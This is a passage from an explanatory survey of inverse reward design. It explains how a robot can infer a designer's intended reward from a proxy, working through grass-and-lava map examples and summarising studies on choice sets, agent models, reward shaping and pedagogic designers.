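In the example, the designer might write SG for the training map and S for the new map. A literal robot would see a contradiction about grass. Under independent design, the two rewards don't conflict, because the new map has no grass and both rewards lead to the lava shortcut there. The posterior is 20% S*, 80% SG* and 0.1% SGL*, the same as if she had written SG for both maps.

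The joint formula gave 14%, 86% and 0.1% for a single SG covering both maps. This differs slightly from the independent result because the two formulas compare SG with different alternatives. In joint design, SG is the single best proxy for a designer who wants SG*, since S leads the robot over the grass and SGL adds a three-minute detour. In independent design, SG ties with SGL on the training map and with S on the new one, so choosing it twice is weaker evidence for SG*. A robot therefore needs to know whether the designer chose one proxy for all the maps or one for each, as well as which maps she used.

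### How people did with each method

The researchers compared the two methods in two main studies, both with participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first, 30 people used sliders to set the weights of a reward for a robot crossing a grid of colored terrains. None of the five maps contained every terrain. Each person worked on the maps separately and then on all five together. In the second study, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. The order of the methods varied between participants.

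The main measure of quality was regret, meaning how much less true reward the robot got than the best possible behavior would have, on environments outside the training set (100 of them in the grid study). Across the two studies, independent design took 51.4% less time on average than joint design and led to 69.8% less regret. Participants also found it easier, and in the grid study they gave it an average rating of 5.49 for speed and ease, against 2.35 for joint design.

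Some of this advantage could have come from the inference rather than from dividing up the work, because the robot in the joint condition took the proxy literally in the first comparison. The researchers therefore applied inverse reward design to the jointly written rewards as well. This lowered regret in the grid study, but independent design remained significantly better in both studies. So the separate proxies gave the robot better evidence than a single proxy for the same maps.

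Three further grid studies, with 80 participants each, examined when independent design helps. The savings across them were smaller, at 25.7% of the time and 43.6% of the regret. One study varied how many terrains appeared on each map. Independent design was better when a map had three or four of the five terrains, and about equal to joint design when it had two or all five. With two terrains the trade-off is easy under either method, and with all five the designer has to set every weight on every map anyway. Another study varied the number of maps. Independent design gave lower regret and was easier throughout, but it saved significant time only with five maps, not three, seven or nine.

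The remaining study varied how many rewards would produce the target route on each map. These rewards are called the feasible set. A smaller feasible set made designers take longer on a map, but it led to lower regret on new maps. For example, any grass penalty above 2 works on the running example's training map, so the designer finds a suitable value almost immediately, but the robot learns little about the true one. On another map with two patches of grass, crossing the first might save two minutes and crossing the second four. If she wants the robot to avoid the first patch and cross the second, the penalty must be between 2 and 4. She may need several attempts to find a suitable value, but the robot then knows the penalty to within two points.

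Independent design works best when many rewards are acceptable on each test map but few are acceptable on all of them. It reduced regret significantly when the feasible sets, the rewards acceptable on each map, were large. When the sets were small, the improvement was smaller and not significant. Regret was highest when the sets were large and also had many rewards in common, because a reward that passed every test could still be far from the true one.

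None of these studies tested what designers foresee. The researchers chose the maps and showed participants the route that a hidden true reward would produce, and participants looked for weights that reproduced it. This let the researchers measure regret, which requires a known true reward. But participants could not forget about lava, because they did not have to think of the situations or decide what the robot should do in them. The results support independent design as a way of getting information from people about known environments, but they do not show how often a missing penalty is an oversight.

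### A proxy that does not depend on the environment

Marklund and colleagues assume that the proxy is independent of the environment, given the true reward. The environment in their paper is the one where the agent finally acts, and the designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about it. A noisy optimizer who tests on one fixed map also satisfies this assumption, because her proxy depends on the test map but not on where the robot goes afterwards. The assumption would lead back to the copying model if it applied to the maps the designer tested on.

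Under this assumption, a robot's surroundings do not change how it should interpret its reward. With even odds about what the designer foresaw, a robot given SG would assign SGL* a 24% probability, whether it was on a lawn or beside a lava field. That is reasonable if nobody expected the lava, but less so if designers usually know roughly where their robots will work. If there is an 80% chance that the designer of a robot that meets lava had expected it, the probability of SGL* after SG falls to 10%, because an omission is stronger evidence when the missing thing is common in the places the robot was built for.

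Marklund and colleagues use the independence assumption to prove a lower bound on how much information about the true reward a safe proxy must contain. The bound is the product of two factors. The first grows with the number of bits needed to identify a single safe outcome. The second is one divided by an outcome's attainability, which is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring that outcome about. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, the second factor is at least a million. Because the designer doesn't know which safe outcomes will be available, she in effect has to supply a long list of them.

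The paper's example is a coding agent that runs a company's software. Describing one outcome in full might take terabytes, and the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, which rules out ordinary generalization. A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but the paper argues that the plan could still include an enormous number of groups.

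The second factor is in effect a result of the designer not knowing the environment. A designer who knew which outcomes were attainable could concentrate on those. This helps explain why rewards that work well on a test map can be so short. SG needs only two numbers because it has to handle only two routes, but this also makes it a poor guide to anything beyond them. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the reward as the agent acts, which would allow the proxy to depend on the environment.

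### Finding out what the designer foresaw

The most direct evidence is the set of environments on which the designer tested the reward. He and Dragan assume that the robot observes this set. A robot developed in simulation could get it from the test files, but these are an imperfect record of what the designer considered. She may have thought about lava without building a map for it, and the robot would then mistake a deliberate omission from the reward for an oversight. The files may also contain thousands of maps on which nobody watched the robot, which would lead it to treat oversights as decisions. The inference depends on whether she would have noticed bad behavior on a map and changed the reward because of it.

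Written documentation can help with this. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a standard document that developers would keep up to date for as long as a system is in use. They meant it to make developers accountable, not to help a robot infer what they want, but several of its entries bear on the anticipated situations:

- The evaluation environment entry asks for exhaustive details of how the developers tested the system before release, including the parameter ranges of any simulation.
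- Under environment details, developers state which dynamics they brought into the optimization and which they left outside it.
- Known failure modes covers earlier cases of reward hacking in the same field, and how the current system avoids them.
- The changelog records each update and the reason for it.

An entry for "oversight metrics" is especially useful for interpreting omissions, because developers use it to list quantities that they monitor but have left out of the reward, such as differences in performance between demographic groups, and to explain why. A designer who lists lava crossings there cares about lava even though she left it out of her reward. The noisy-optimizer model doesn't account for such a designer. Under that model, her omission would count as evidence that she didn't mind lava, when she had only decided to deal with it in some other way.

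A robot can also ask the designer directly. In He and Dragan's method, it picks an environment from a large simulated collection and asks her for a reward that works there. That environment then joins the anticipated situations, so the robot no longer has to guess whether she considered it. In the running example, a robot that had received SG should show her the new map. She will write SGL for the two maps 99.9% of the time if she minds lava, but 3.5% of the time if her true reward is SG*, so her answer almost settles which is the case.

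The robot chooses the environment by estimating how much each possible question would reduce its uncertainty about the true reward. He and Dragan compared this with picking environments at random and with picking the ones that looked hardest, where other cars and traffic cones were closest. They asked 14 robotics experts to design rewards for a simulated car changing lanes, without showing them a target route, so the experts had to decide what good driving looked like. The rewards the experts wrote with the robot's questions led to the fewest violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, in a separate set of environments.

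The crowded scenes often revealed little, probably because the experts' earlier rewards already dealt with them. In one environment the robot suggested, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. The situations that look dangerous in advance may therefore be a poor guide to the ones a designer has missed. The experiment did not measure which situations the experts would have thought of unaided, since a computer chose the environments under all three methods.

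The robot can only ask about environments that its simulator can produce, so it cannot ask about lava unless someone has put lava into the simulator. He and Dragan note that their method works best when the collection of environments covers everything the robot will meet after release, and that it does not protect against situations outside that collection.

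## Which other rewards could the designer have written?

A designer can know about a hazard and still leave it out of her reward because she has no way to express it. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Alice trains a perception system to recognize grass and dirt, then defines her reward in terms of the system's outputs. If the system cannot detect lava, she cannot write a penalty for it, even if she wants the robot to avoid it. The robot can learn what she wants from her choice of reward only by comparing it with the rewards she could have written but didn't, so it needs to know which rewards were available to her.

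### A menu without a lava term

Suppose the designer weighed both maps but could write only S or SG. With β = 1 and equal priors, a robot that receives SG gets these results:

| True reward | Total value of S | Total value of SG | Likelihood of SG | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S* | −4 | −6 | 0.119 | 8% |
| SG* | −7 | −6 | 0.731 | 46% |
| SGL* | −17 | −16 | 0.731 | 46% |

Both proxies send the robot over the lava, so a designer who minds lava loses the same ten points whichever she writes, and her choice reflects only what she thinks about grass. When SGL was also on the menu and she chose the same proxy for the same two maps, the probability of SGL* was only 0.1%, because she had turned down a much better option. The robot therefore takes the detour if its model of her options has no lava term, and the lava shortcut if the model includes one.

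A robot that is unsure which menu the designer had can average over the possible menus, just as it can average over anticipated situations. Here it takes the detour if it assigns at least a 49% probability to her menu having no lava term.

The robot's software shows which features a reward could use, but those features may depend on what the designer wants. Designers often build the features themselves, and they are more likely to build a lava detector if they mind lava. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) describes the same problem with shoppers. An online store recommends products based on what it knows about a customer, so the options she sees already reflect her tastes, and a model that ignores this gives biased estimates of her preferences. Suppose that designers who mind lava build a detector 80% of the time and other designers 20% of the time. If the robot finds no detector,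 the probability of SGL* falls from 46% to 18%, and the robot drives over the lava.

### Ten ways to write the same thing

The number of proxies on the menu also affects the posterior, even when many of them lead to the same behavior. For a designer who considered only the training map, the original menu had one proxy that led to the grass shortcut (S) and two that led to the dirt road (SG and SGL), and the posterior on S* was 11%. If ten proxies, including SG, led to the dirt road, perhaps differing only in the size of the grass penalty, the posterior on S* would rise to 23%, though nothing about the designer has changed. With a hundred such proxies it would be 32%, almost back at the prior.

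This happens because the rule gives each proxy its own share of the probability. For a designer who only wants speed, every dirt-road proxy is a mistake, and adding more of them raises her chance of choosing one. In the model, that chance is 21% with the original menu and 58% with the longer one. SG is then weaker evidence that she minds grass.

The range of a continuous scale can also change what the robot infers about the designer. Suppose the designer sets the grass penalty on a slider, and any penalty above 2 makes the robot take the dirt road. If the slider runs from 0 to 3 and the designer chooses 3, the robot assigns S* a probability of 5%. If it runs from 0 to 20, the same penalty leads the robot to assign S* a probability of 22%.

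The cause is Luce's choice rule, named after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, which makes the probability of an option equal to its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the options. The Boltzmann rule is the version in which desirability is the exponential of value. Economists illustrate the difficulty with a commuter who is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus. If the bus company adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color, Luce's rule gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the commuter's probability of driving falls from one half to one third. It is more natural to expect her to still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses.

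Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested this in *LESS is More* with paths on a grid. Participants on Mechanical Turk saw an obstacle with equally long routes around it. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% of those who chose a good route went left. Another group saw the same left route and three similar routes on the right, and 41% of them went left. The Boltzmann rule predicted 23%. The team's own model predicted 47.5%, which did not differ significantly from the observed 41%, though this comparison included only 37 people.

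Their model divides the weight of each option by how much it resembles the options on the menu, itself included:

P(option) ∝ exp(value of option) / total similarity to all options

Ten identical options each get a tenth of the weight, so together they count as one option. Weighting proxies this way on the training map, with similarity measured by the robot's behavior, would give 8% S*, 46% SG* and 46% SGL*, no matter how many proxies led to the dirt road.

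Nobody appears to have applied this correction to proxy rewards. The demonstration shortcut Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used has a similar effect, because it sums over routes instead of proxies. It can still suffer from duplicate routes, the problem Bobu and colleagues set out to solve.

A correction for similar proxies would have to compare how they behave in the situations the designer anticipated. SG and SGL are duplicates if she considered only the training map, but very different if she considered both maps. The correction would also depend on how she searches for a proxy. Bobu and colleagues showed people drawings in which three similar paths were easy to spot, but a designer looking at ten lists of weights may not notice that they all produce the same behavior. If she changes weights haphazardly until she gives up, the number of proxies that lead to the dirt road affects how often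 she ends up with one of them, so merging them would be a mistake.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, found a related problem in training language models on human comparisons. Near-copies of an answer can significantly change the rewards that the standard method learns. Each person chooses between only two answers, so the duplicates are in the dataset instead of on a single menu. The standard method ranks answers by their average win rate against the other answers in the dataset, and adding copies changes that comparison set. The problem arises when annotators disagree; with a single annotator and enough comparisons, the method recovers the right rewards. The proposed repair resembles the one for paths and gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others. In a case study with language models as annotators, added copies affected the repaired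 method much less than the standard one.

### When the robot assumes the wrong menu

Suppose again that the designer considered both maps and could write only S or SG. The robot receives SG but may be wrong about what else she could have written.

| Menu the robot assumes | S* | SG* | SGL* | Choice on training map | Choice on new map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S and SG (correct) | 8% | 46% | 46% | dirt | detour |
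| S, SG and SGL | 14% | 86% | 0.1% | dirt | lava |
| SG and SGL | 50% | 50% | 0.05% | grass | lava |

In the last row, the robot does not know that she could have written S, so it misses the evidence that she minds grass. It also believes that she turned down SGL, which was never available. If her true reward is SGL*, this robot gets both maps wrong, including the one where obeying her proxy would have worked.

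Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, classify such errors by how the assumed menu overlaps with the real one, and by whether the person had access to the best option on either menu. In four grid worlds with lava, a simulated person gave the best demonstration on their menu, and the robot interpreted it using a different menu. Each kind of error had 24 randomly generated cases. Regret here is the true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the real menu, so negative regret means the wrong menu helped.

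| Robot's assumed menu | Person had the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out real options | yes | 0.04 |
| Adds imaginary options | yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | yes | −0.001 |
| Adds imaginary options | no | 0.228 |
| Does both | no | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, since a wrong menu often left the robot's behavior unchanged. The high average in the last row came from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. In these cases, the person's best available demonstration could be the worst option on the robot's assumed menu, which led the robot to infer roughly the opposite of what the person wanted.

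If the designer wants SGL* and the robot assumes the full menu, the missing lava term belongs in the fourth row. The robot drives over the lava and loses seven points compared with the detour. If she wants SG*, the same assumption belongs in the second row and saves three minutes, because she is happy with the lava shortcut. The robot cannot tell which error it is making, because that depends on the true reward it is trying to infer. Under the correct menu's probabilities, wrongly assuming the full menu loses 1.6 points on average.

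People can also overlook available options. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because she didn't notice the cheaper packet, and a robot that concludes she likes flashy packaging. They also simulated a person who considered only routes that ended at the goal, because "goal" suggests an ending. The robot assumed the person had also considered stopping elsewhere, and its inference was much worse if the person had overlooked even one route that avoided the lava.

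One mistake the robot can easily detect is a menu that omits the reward it receives. If it assumes the menu contains only S and SG but then receives SGL, it can infer that its menu is wrong and fall back on a safe policy.

### Is it safer to assume too many options or too few?

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large menu when in doubt, because this makes the most harmful kind of error less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend assuming a small one. In their example, someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee cannot keep the cup level and spills some. If the robot assumes that the person could have made any movement, it may conclude that they wanted to spill the coffee.

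Jonnavittula and Losey analyze a person who always picks the best available option. They prove that a robot can become certain of the wrong reward if it assumes the person had more options than they really did. If it assumes too few, it will at worst learn nothing. In the running example, a robot that assumed SG was the only reward the designer could have written would keep its prior of one third on each candidate and take the detour.

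The proof covers menus that leave out real options but add no imaginary ones. The menu of SG and SGL is as short as the correct one, but SGL is imaginary, and that menu gave the worst results. Without some knowledge of the real menu, the robot can be certain to avoid imaginary options only if its assumed menu contains just the proxy it received.

The two papers also reach different conclusions about confidence. In the simulations by Freedman and colleagues, leaving out real options tended to make the robot overconfident, but Jonnavittula and Losey prove that it makes the robot more cautious. Duplicate options may explain part of the difference, since the proof assumes perfect choice and no ties. Adding an option that would have been much better under some candidate rewards makes the robot more confident, as when SGL joins S and SG on both maps, but adding a copy of the chosen option makes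 an imperfect chooser's decision less informative.

Waiting for a person to show every option they have takes too long. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that someone with two options and a β of 5 has at most a 29% chance of showing the worse one in 50 demonstrations. They instead have the robot generate alternatives that are similar to the demonstration or simpler, such as the same movement with some noise or with fewer joystick commands. They tested this with ten students, who taught a robot arm three tasks that they could not demonstrate properly. The robot estimated the intended rewards more accurately, and behaved better, than one that assumed people could demonstrate anything.

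Neither paper tested its advice on written rewards. A similar method for proxies might compare each one only with shorter versions of itself. SGL would be compared with SG, so writing a lava penalty would still count as evidence that the designer minded lava, but SG would be compared with S, so leaving the penalty out would never count as evidence that she didn't. However, the robot would also ignore deliberate omissions, so it would take an unwanted detour even if the designer had considered lava and decided it didn't matter.

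### Menus that the robot chooses

The robot can avoid guessing which proxies the designer considered by choosing the menu for her. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, it repeatedly shows her a few proxies and asks which works best in the training environment. Her rejected alternatives are exactly the other proxies shown, and the robot can leave out duplicates. The sum over the menu also becomes short enough to compute. Jeon and colleagues point out that the usual arrangement, in which the designer writes her own proxy, has the advantage of letting her search a menu too large for anyone to list.

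Small menus can also reveal preferences that a large menu does not. A perfect designer who chooses from a full menu of ten proxies gives one of ten possible answers, and she would give the same answer if asked again. If she compares the proxies two at a time, she can reveal her complete ranking, which is one of up to 3,628,800. The extra information is about proxies she would never have written because a better one was available.

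In the paper's example, Alice writes a reward for a program that buys flights. She dislikes layovers and overnight flights, and her reward makes the program buy a $7 nonstop daytime flight in the training environment. She never needed to penalize overnight flights to get this result, so the program cannot infer from her reward whether she dislikes them. It then asks her to choose between two rewards that both ignore layovers. One would make it buy a $6 overnight flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither reward is what she wants, but she picks the second, and the program learns that she dislikes overnight flights.

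The researchers compared randomly chosen small menus with a full menu of 10,000 proxies, asking up to 20 questions. The full menu gave better results on the first question, but after about five questions, the small menus led to less regret in new environments. Menus that the robot selected for their expected information did even better than random ones.

A simulated designer gave all the answers, using the Boltzmann rule with a β of 0.5, and the robot assumed the same rule and the same β. The result therefore shows what small menus can reveal if the designer model is exactly right. Real designers might find small menus easier than the simulation implies, because the simulated designer had no extra difficulty with long ones. But the researchers warn that two bad rewards can be hard to compare when they lead to very different behavior. They suggest letting the designer adjust a few weights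 while the robot keeps the rest fixed. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) asked practitioners to choose between reward functions on behalf of someone else. It tested whether a measure of alignment helped them choose well, not what a robot should infer from their choices.

In further simulations, the true reward depended on combinations of features, while every proxy on the menu was a weighted sum of individual features. The robot could still learn about the combinations, because the inference uses the behavior each proxy produces, not its formula. So a designer's choice can reveal a preference that none of the proxies has a term for, as long as the proxies behave differently in the relevant situations. When the robot wrongly assumed that the true reward was also a weighted sum of individual features, it became confident and performed badly.

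None of this helps with lava if the designer only sees the training map, where SG and SGL are still tied. The researchers list this as a limitation and propose designing new environments as well as new menus. *CRED* (2026) combines the two for a related kind of question, in which people compare robot movements instead of rewards. Its user study had 25 participants.

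## What did the designer expect the robot to do with the reward?

The calculations so far have assumed that the designer expected the robot to plan perfectly. Her belief about how the robot will behave is called her agent model. If the robot is wrong about her agent model, it will misjudge what each proxy on the menu was worth to her, even if it knows her maps and her menu exactly.

### A learner that never finds the shortcut

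Suppose the designer trains a weak learner on the training map. It discovers the dirt road early, keeps using it and never tries the grass. The learner takes the dirt road whether the reward is S, SG or SGL, so the designer has no reason to add a penalty, and she ships S. A more capable robot later receives S and has to work out what she wants.

If this robot assumes that she expected a perfect planner, it infers that S would have sent the planner over the grass and that she accepted this. With β = 1, it assigns S* a probability of 72%, as before, and drives over the lava. If it knows about the weak learner, every proxy is worth −4 to her under every true reward. The likelihood of S is then one third under each true reward, so the probabilities stay at one third each and the robot takes the detour.

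The table gives the posterior on S*, SG* and SGL* for four agent models, when the designer considered only the training map.

| What the designer expected | After S | After SG |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect planner | 72%, 14%, 14% | 11%, 44%, 44% |
| A noisy planner | 60%, 20%, 20% | 19%, 40%, 40% |
| A learner that never finds the grass | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| A robot that interprets the reward | 72%, 14%, 14% | 11%, 44%, 44% |

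Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the noisy planner as their agent model. Here it chooses routes by the Boltzmann rule with a β of 1, so it crosses the grass 88% of the time under S and 27% of the time under SG. The two proxies produce less distinct behavior than they would with a perfect planner, so the designer's choice between them reveals less. A robot that interprets its reward acts like a perfect planner on this map, crossing the grass after S and taking the dirt road after SG. The robot and the perfect planner differ once the designer also considers the new map.

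If the robot considers the perfect planner and the weak learner equally likely, it infers from S a 53% probability for S* and 23% for each of the others, and it still drives over the lava. It takes the detour only if it is at least 84% sure that her learner could not find the shortcut. *Supervised Reward Inference (2025)* describes the same difficulty for robots that learn from behavior, where many combinations of a reward and a planner explain the same actions and a wrong assumption about the planner can badly distort the inferred reward.

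The inference depends on what the designer believed, even if she was wrong. If she had shipped S without running the learner, believing it would plan perfectly, 72% would be the correct answer. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, build a framework on such beliefs. They call a reward "human-sufficient" if every behavior the designer thinks the robot might choose would meet her expectations in the world as she pictures it. In their example, the designer confuses a switch that leads to a safe state with one that leads to an unsafe state, so any reward that satisfies her sends the robot to the unsafe state. They conclude that there may be no single true reward that suits both her picture and the real world, and that inverse reward design therefore cannot work in such cases.

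That conclusion depends on the designer being able to reward only pressing one switch or the other. Rewards in the example attach to actions, and the robot cannot act after it reaches an end state. If the designer could reward arriving at the safe state, that reward would suit both worlds. The example still shows that a reward for a means to an end reflects the designer's beliefs about what the means leads to. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models (2025)* studies a related case, in which a user leaves out a subgoal because the user and the agent understand the task differently.

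### When the true reward is the wrong one to write

The agent limits that Singh and colleagues studied can give even a flawless designer a reason to write something other than her true reward. With the noisy planner, for example, if the designer wants SG* and writes SG, the robot strays onto the grass 27% of the time and earns −4.27 on average. If she raises the grass penalty from 3 to 30, it almost never strays and earns −4. She therefore does better to write the exaggerated penalty, but a robot that later took it literally would go much too far out of its way to avoid grass.

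If the designer can choose the true reward, the optimal reward can't do worse than the true one, and it can do better if the agent is limited. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) conjecture that this advantage disappears for an agent without limits, since it would already do as well as possible with the true reward.

Singh and colleagues demonstrated the argument with the Hungry-Thirsty task. An agent lives on a six-by-six grid, which barriers divide into four rooms connected by gaps. Food is in one corner and water in another, and their positions change between lifetimes but not within one. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink. Eating works only if the agent is at the food and not thirsty, and it relieves hunger for one step. Drinking at the water ends thirst, which then returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The agent's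 fitness, which serves as the true reward, is the number of steps it spends not hungry, so drinking does not directly increase it.

The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each situation. After every step it moves the estimate toward the reward it has just received plus its best estimate for the next situation. The value of food therefore spreads backward only gradually, and the agent has to learn that a drink on the far side of the grid makes a later meal possible. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. This one produced the most eating:

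| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent gets 0.04 more per step when it is not thirsty, which amounts to a small bonus for drinking. Every reward that beat the best food-only reward had a bonus of this kind, and performance peaked at 0.04. When the bonus was too large, the agent drank enough but did not eat enough. The slightly negative values for hunger probably help too, because they make untried actions look better than tried ones.

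Someone who read this reward literally would wrongly conclude that the designer cares about thirst and, since 1.0 is more than 0.5, that she prefers a well-fed agent to be thirsty. The agent is so rarely fed that the researchers ignored the bottom row when they measured the thirst penalty.

A bonus for drinking is therefore ambiguous. Suppose a designer who cares about water for its own sake would include the bonus 90% of the time. A designer who cares only about food might include it 10% of the time for a perfect planner, which doesn't need it, but 80% of the time for a slow learner. If both kinds of designer were equally likely beforehand, seeing the bonus raises the probability that the designer cares about water to 90% with the planner, but only to 53% with the learner. The size of the bonus is better evidence. A small bonus is consistent with wanting to help the learner, while one large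 enough to keep the agent at the water would work against a designer who wanted it to eat, unless she had misjudged the effect, as many of the experts in a later study did.

The bonus is also evidence about the task, because it shows that the designer thought drinking helped the agent to eat. A later robot can treat that belief as advice and ignore it where it doesn't apply, for instance if the robot never gets thirsty.

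Sorg and colleagues varied how limited an agent was by changing how many steps ahead it planned. The agent is a bird that hunts for a worm at the ends of three corridors, and each time it eats one, a new worm appears elsewhere. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, and the next one can be up to eight steps away. They looked for the best mix of a reward for eating and a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently. The bonus made no difference to a bird that planned zero steps ahead and moved at random, or to one that planned eight or more. At depths in between, it helped greatly, and at some of them it helped as much as two extra steps of planning.

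The effect was even larger when the bird could not see the worm from a distance. Singh, Lewis and colleagues report in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that a bird rewarded only for eating ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, because it got stuck expecting food where it had eaten before. A bird that moved randomly ate 60.5, and one given the best reward ate 408.7. The best reward had a weight of 0.989 on novelty and 0.147 on eating, although the designer cared only about eating.

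Penalties can compensate for a limitation in the same way. In another of Sorg and colleagues' tasks, the agent could not tell apart two squares inside a dark room, and when it was rewarded only for eating, it kept walking in and out of the room on the same side. The best reward penalized places where the agent's predictions tended to fail, so the agent went around the room. A robot with better sensors would be wrong to infer from this penalty that the designer wanted it to stay out of the room.

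Shaping means adding reward for intermediate steps to help a learner. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, so a robot could ignore the additions by considering only what a perfect planner would do. Singh and colleagues point out that this kind of shaping cannot permanently change how an agent behaves, and so cannot make up for a permanent limitation. The bird has to keep exploring all its life, so the designer gives it a novelty bonus that deliberately changes the best policy. A robot can't remove that bonus from the reward without knowing what it was for.

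Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much harm such a bonus can do when an agent treats it as part of the goal. Their agent waits in a common state, passes through a halfway state where it loses one point, reaches a valuable goal and returns to the start. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points, the wait averages 100 steps, and the designer marks the halfway state with a bonus of 5. An agent that keeps returning to the goal earns about one point per step. An agent that stays at the halfway state collects 5 points of proxy reward per step, but its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Hand-written shaping is a common source of such rewards, according to the paper. The danger is greatest when the agent can reach the goal only rarely but can stay at the halfway state indefinitely.

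Some rewards make sense only at one moment in a learner's training. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents (2025)* studies rewards that change with the learner's policy. In one worked case, the learner starts by choosing at random among all actions. The first reward gives the worst action the lowest possible score and every other action the highest. The next also lowers the score of the second-worst action, and so on. Anyone who found only the first reward would think that the designer was indifferent between all the actions except the worst.

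### Rewards tuned for one algorithm

Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), measured how much the best reward changes when the learner changes, using a version of Hungry-Thirsty with 200 steps per episode. They call a reward overfit to a learning setup if some other reward does worse in that setup but better across a wider range of setups.

In their largest experiment, they ranked 5,196 rewards by how many steps the agent spent not hungry over all of training. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward. They repeated this with different discount factors, which set how much the agent values later reward, and different learning rates, which set how much each experience changes its estimates. They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

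Changing the algorithm itself takes more computation, so that comparison used 107 rewards written by experts. All of them encoded the task correctly in at least the easy layouts. The algorithms were Q-learning and three methods that train neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN).

| Rewards compared | Setups | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
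| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that two setups rank two rewards in the same order 53.5% of the time, barely more than chance. PPO and A2C were the exception, at 62.5%. They were also the only two setups with the same best reward. It was the true reward, which gives a point for each step without hunger and nothing else, so a perfect designer using either algorithm would have written exactly what she wanted.

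These figures probably overstate the problem. Each score is an average of only ten runs, and random variation pulls a rank correlation toward zero. One reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, but Booth and colleagues picked it out because the gap was so large. In 30 further runs the gap was smaller, though still significant. Scores over the whole of training also depend on how fast an agent learns, not only on what it finally does. Some rewards also transfer between algorithms. *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning (2024)* reports that state features and extra rewards developed with an algorithm called TD3 also improved the results of two others, PPO and SAC. A good reward can therefore help several learners, even if a different reward works best for each.

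Even so, a robot that doesn't know which algorithm the designer used may misjudge her goal. If it uses its own algorithm to estimate how well each reward on the menu would have served her, its estimates may have almost nothing to do with the results she saw. A proxy that she tuned carefully for her real goal can look like a mediocre choice for that goal, and the robot will then favor some other true reward that makes the choice look sensible, mistaking the quirks of her algorithm for her wishes. Averaging over several plausible algorithms is safer, because it moves the posterior back toward the prior wherever the algorithms disagree.

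The designer could also define the reward twice, as Booth and colleagues recommend, once to specify the task and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn. A robot with both versions could take the first as evidence of what she wants and the second as information about her learning algorithm.

### Designers who expect to be interpreted

So far the designer has expected the robot to pursue her proxy as written. If she knows the robot will try to infer what she meant, she has a reason to write a different proxy.

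Suppose the designer can see both maps and knows that the robot will interpret her proxy with the noisy-optimizer model and assume she saw only the training map. If she gives it S, the robot will take both shortcuts. If she gives it SG or SGL, it will take the dirt road and the detour, because it treats lava as too risky.

| Proxy | Robot's routes | Total value for S* | Total value for SG* | Total value for SGL* |
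|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | grass, lava | −4 | −7 | −17 |
| SG or SGL | dirt, detour | −9 | −9 | −9 |

A designer who minds grass but not lava does best by writing S, which doesn't mention grass. She loses a point on the training map, but this is the only way to get the robot across the lava. A designer who minds lava can write SG and rely on the robot's caution. With β = 1, the probability of SGL* given the proxy SG is therefore 82%. If the designer had considered the same two maps but expected the robot to follow her proxy as written, the probability would be 0.1%.

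Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, study such layers of reasoning for people who demonstrate behavior to a robot. They define four roles:

- The literal human tries to earn as much true reward as possible, with some noise.
- The literal robot infers the true reward on the assumption that the human is literal.
- The pedagogic human chooses demonstrations that will teach the literal robot the true reward.
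- The pedagogic robot infers the true reward on the assumption that the human is pedagogic.

For example, if a path across the grass and a path along the pavement are equally good, a literal human takes either, while a pedagogic human walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. A pedagogic robot that sees someone stay on the pavement therefore concludes that the grass is forbidden, which is too strong an inference if the person was literal. A robot that uses inverse reward design is literal in this scheme, because it assumes the designer was not thinking about how it would interpret the reward.

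Milli and Dragan prove a ranking of the four possible pairs for any task in which the human and the robot share the same payoff:

1. pedagogic human, pedagogic robot
2. pedagogic human, literal robot
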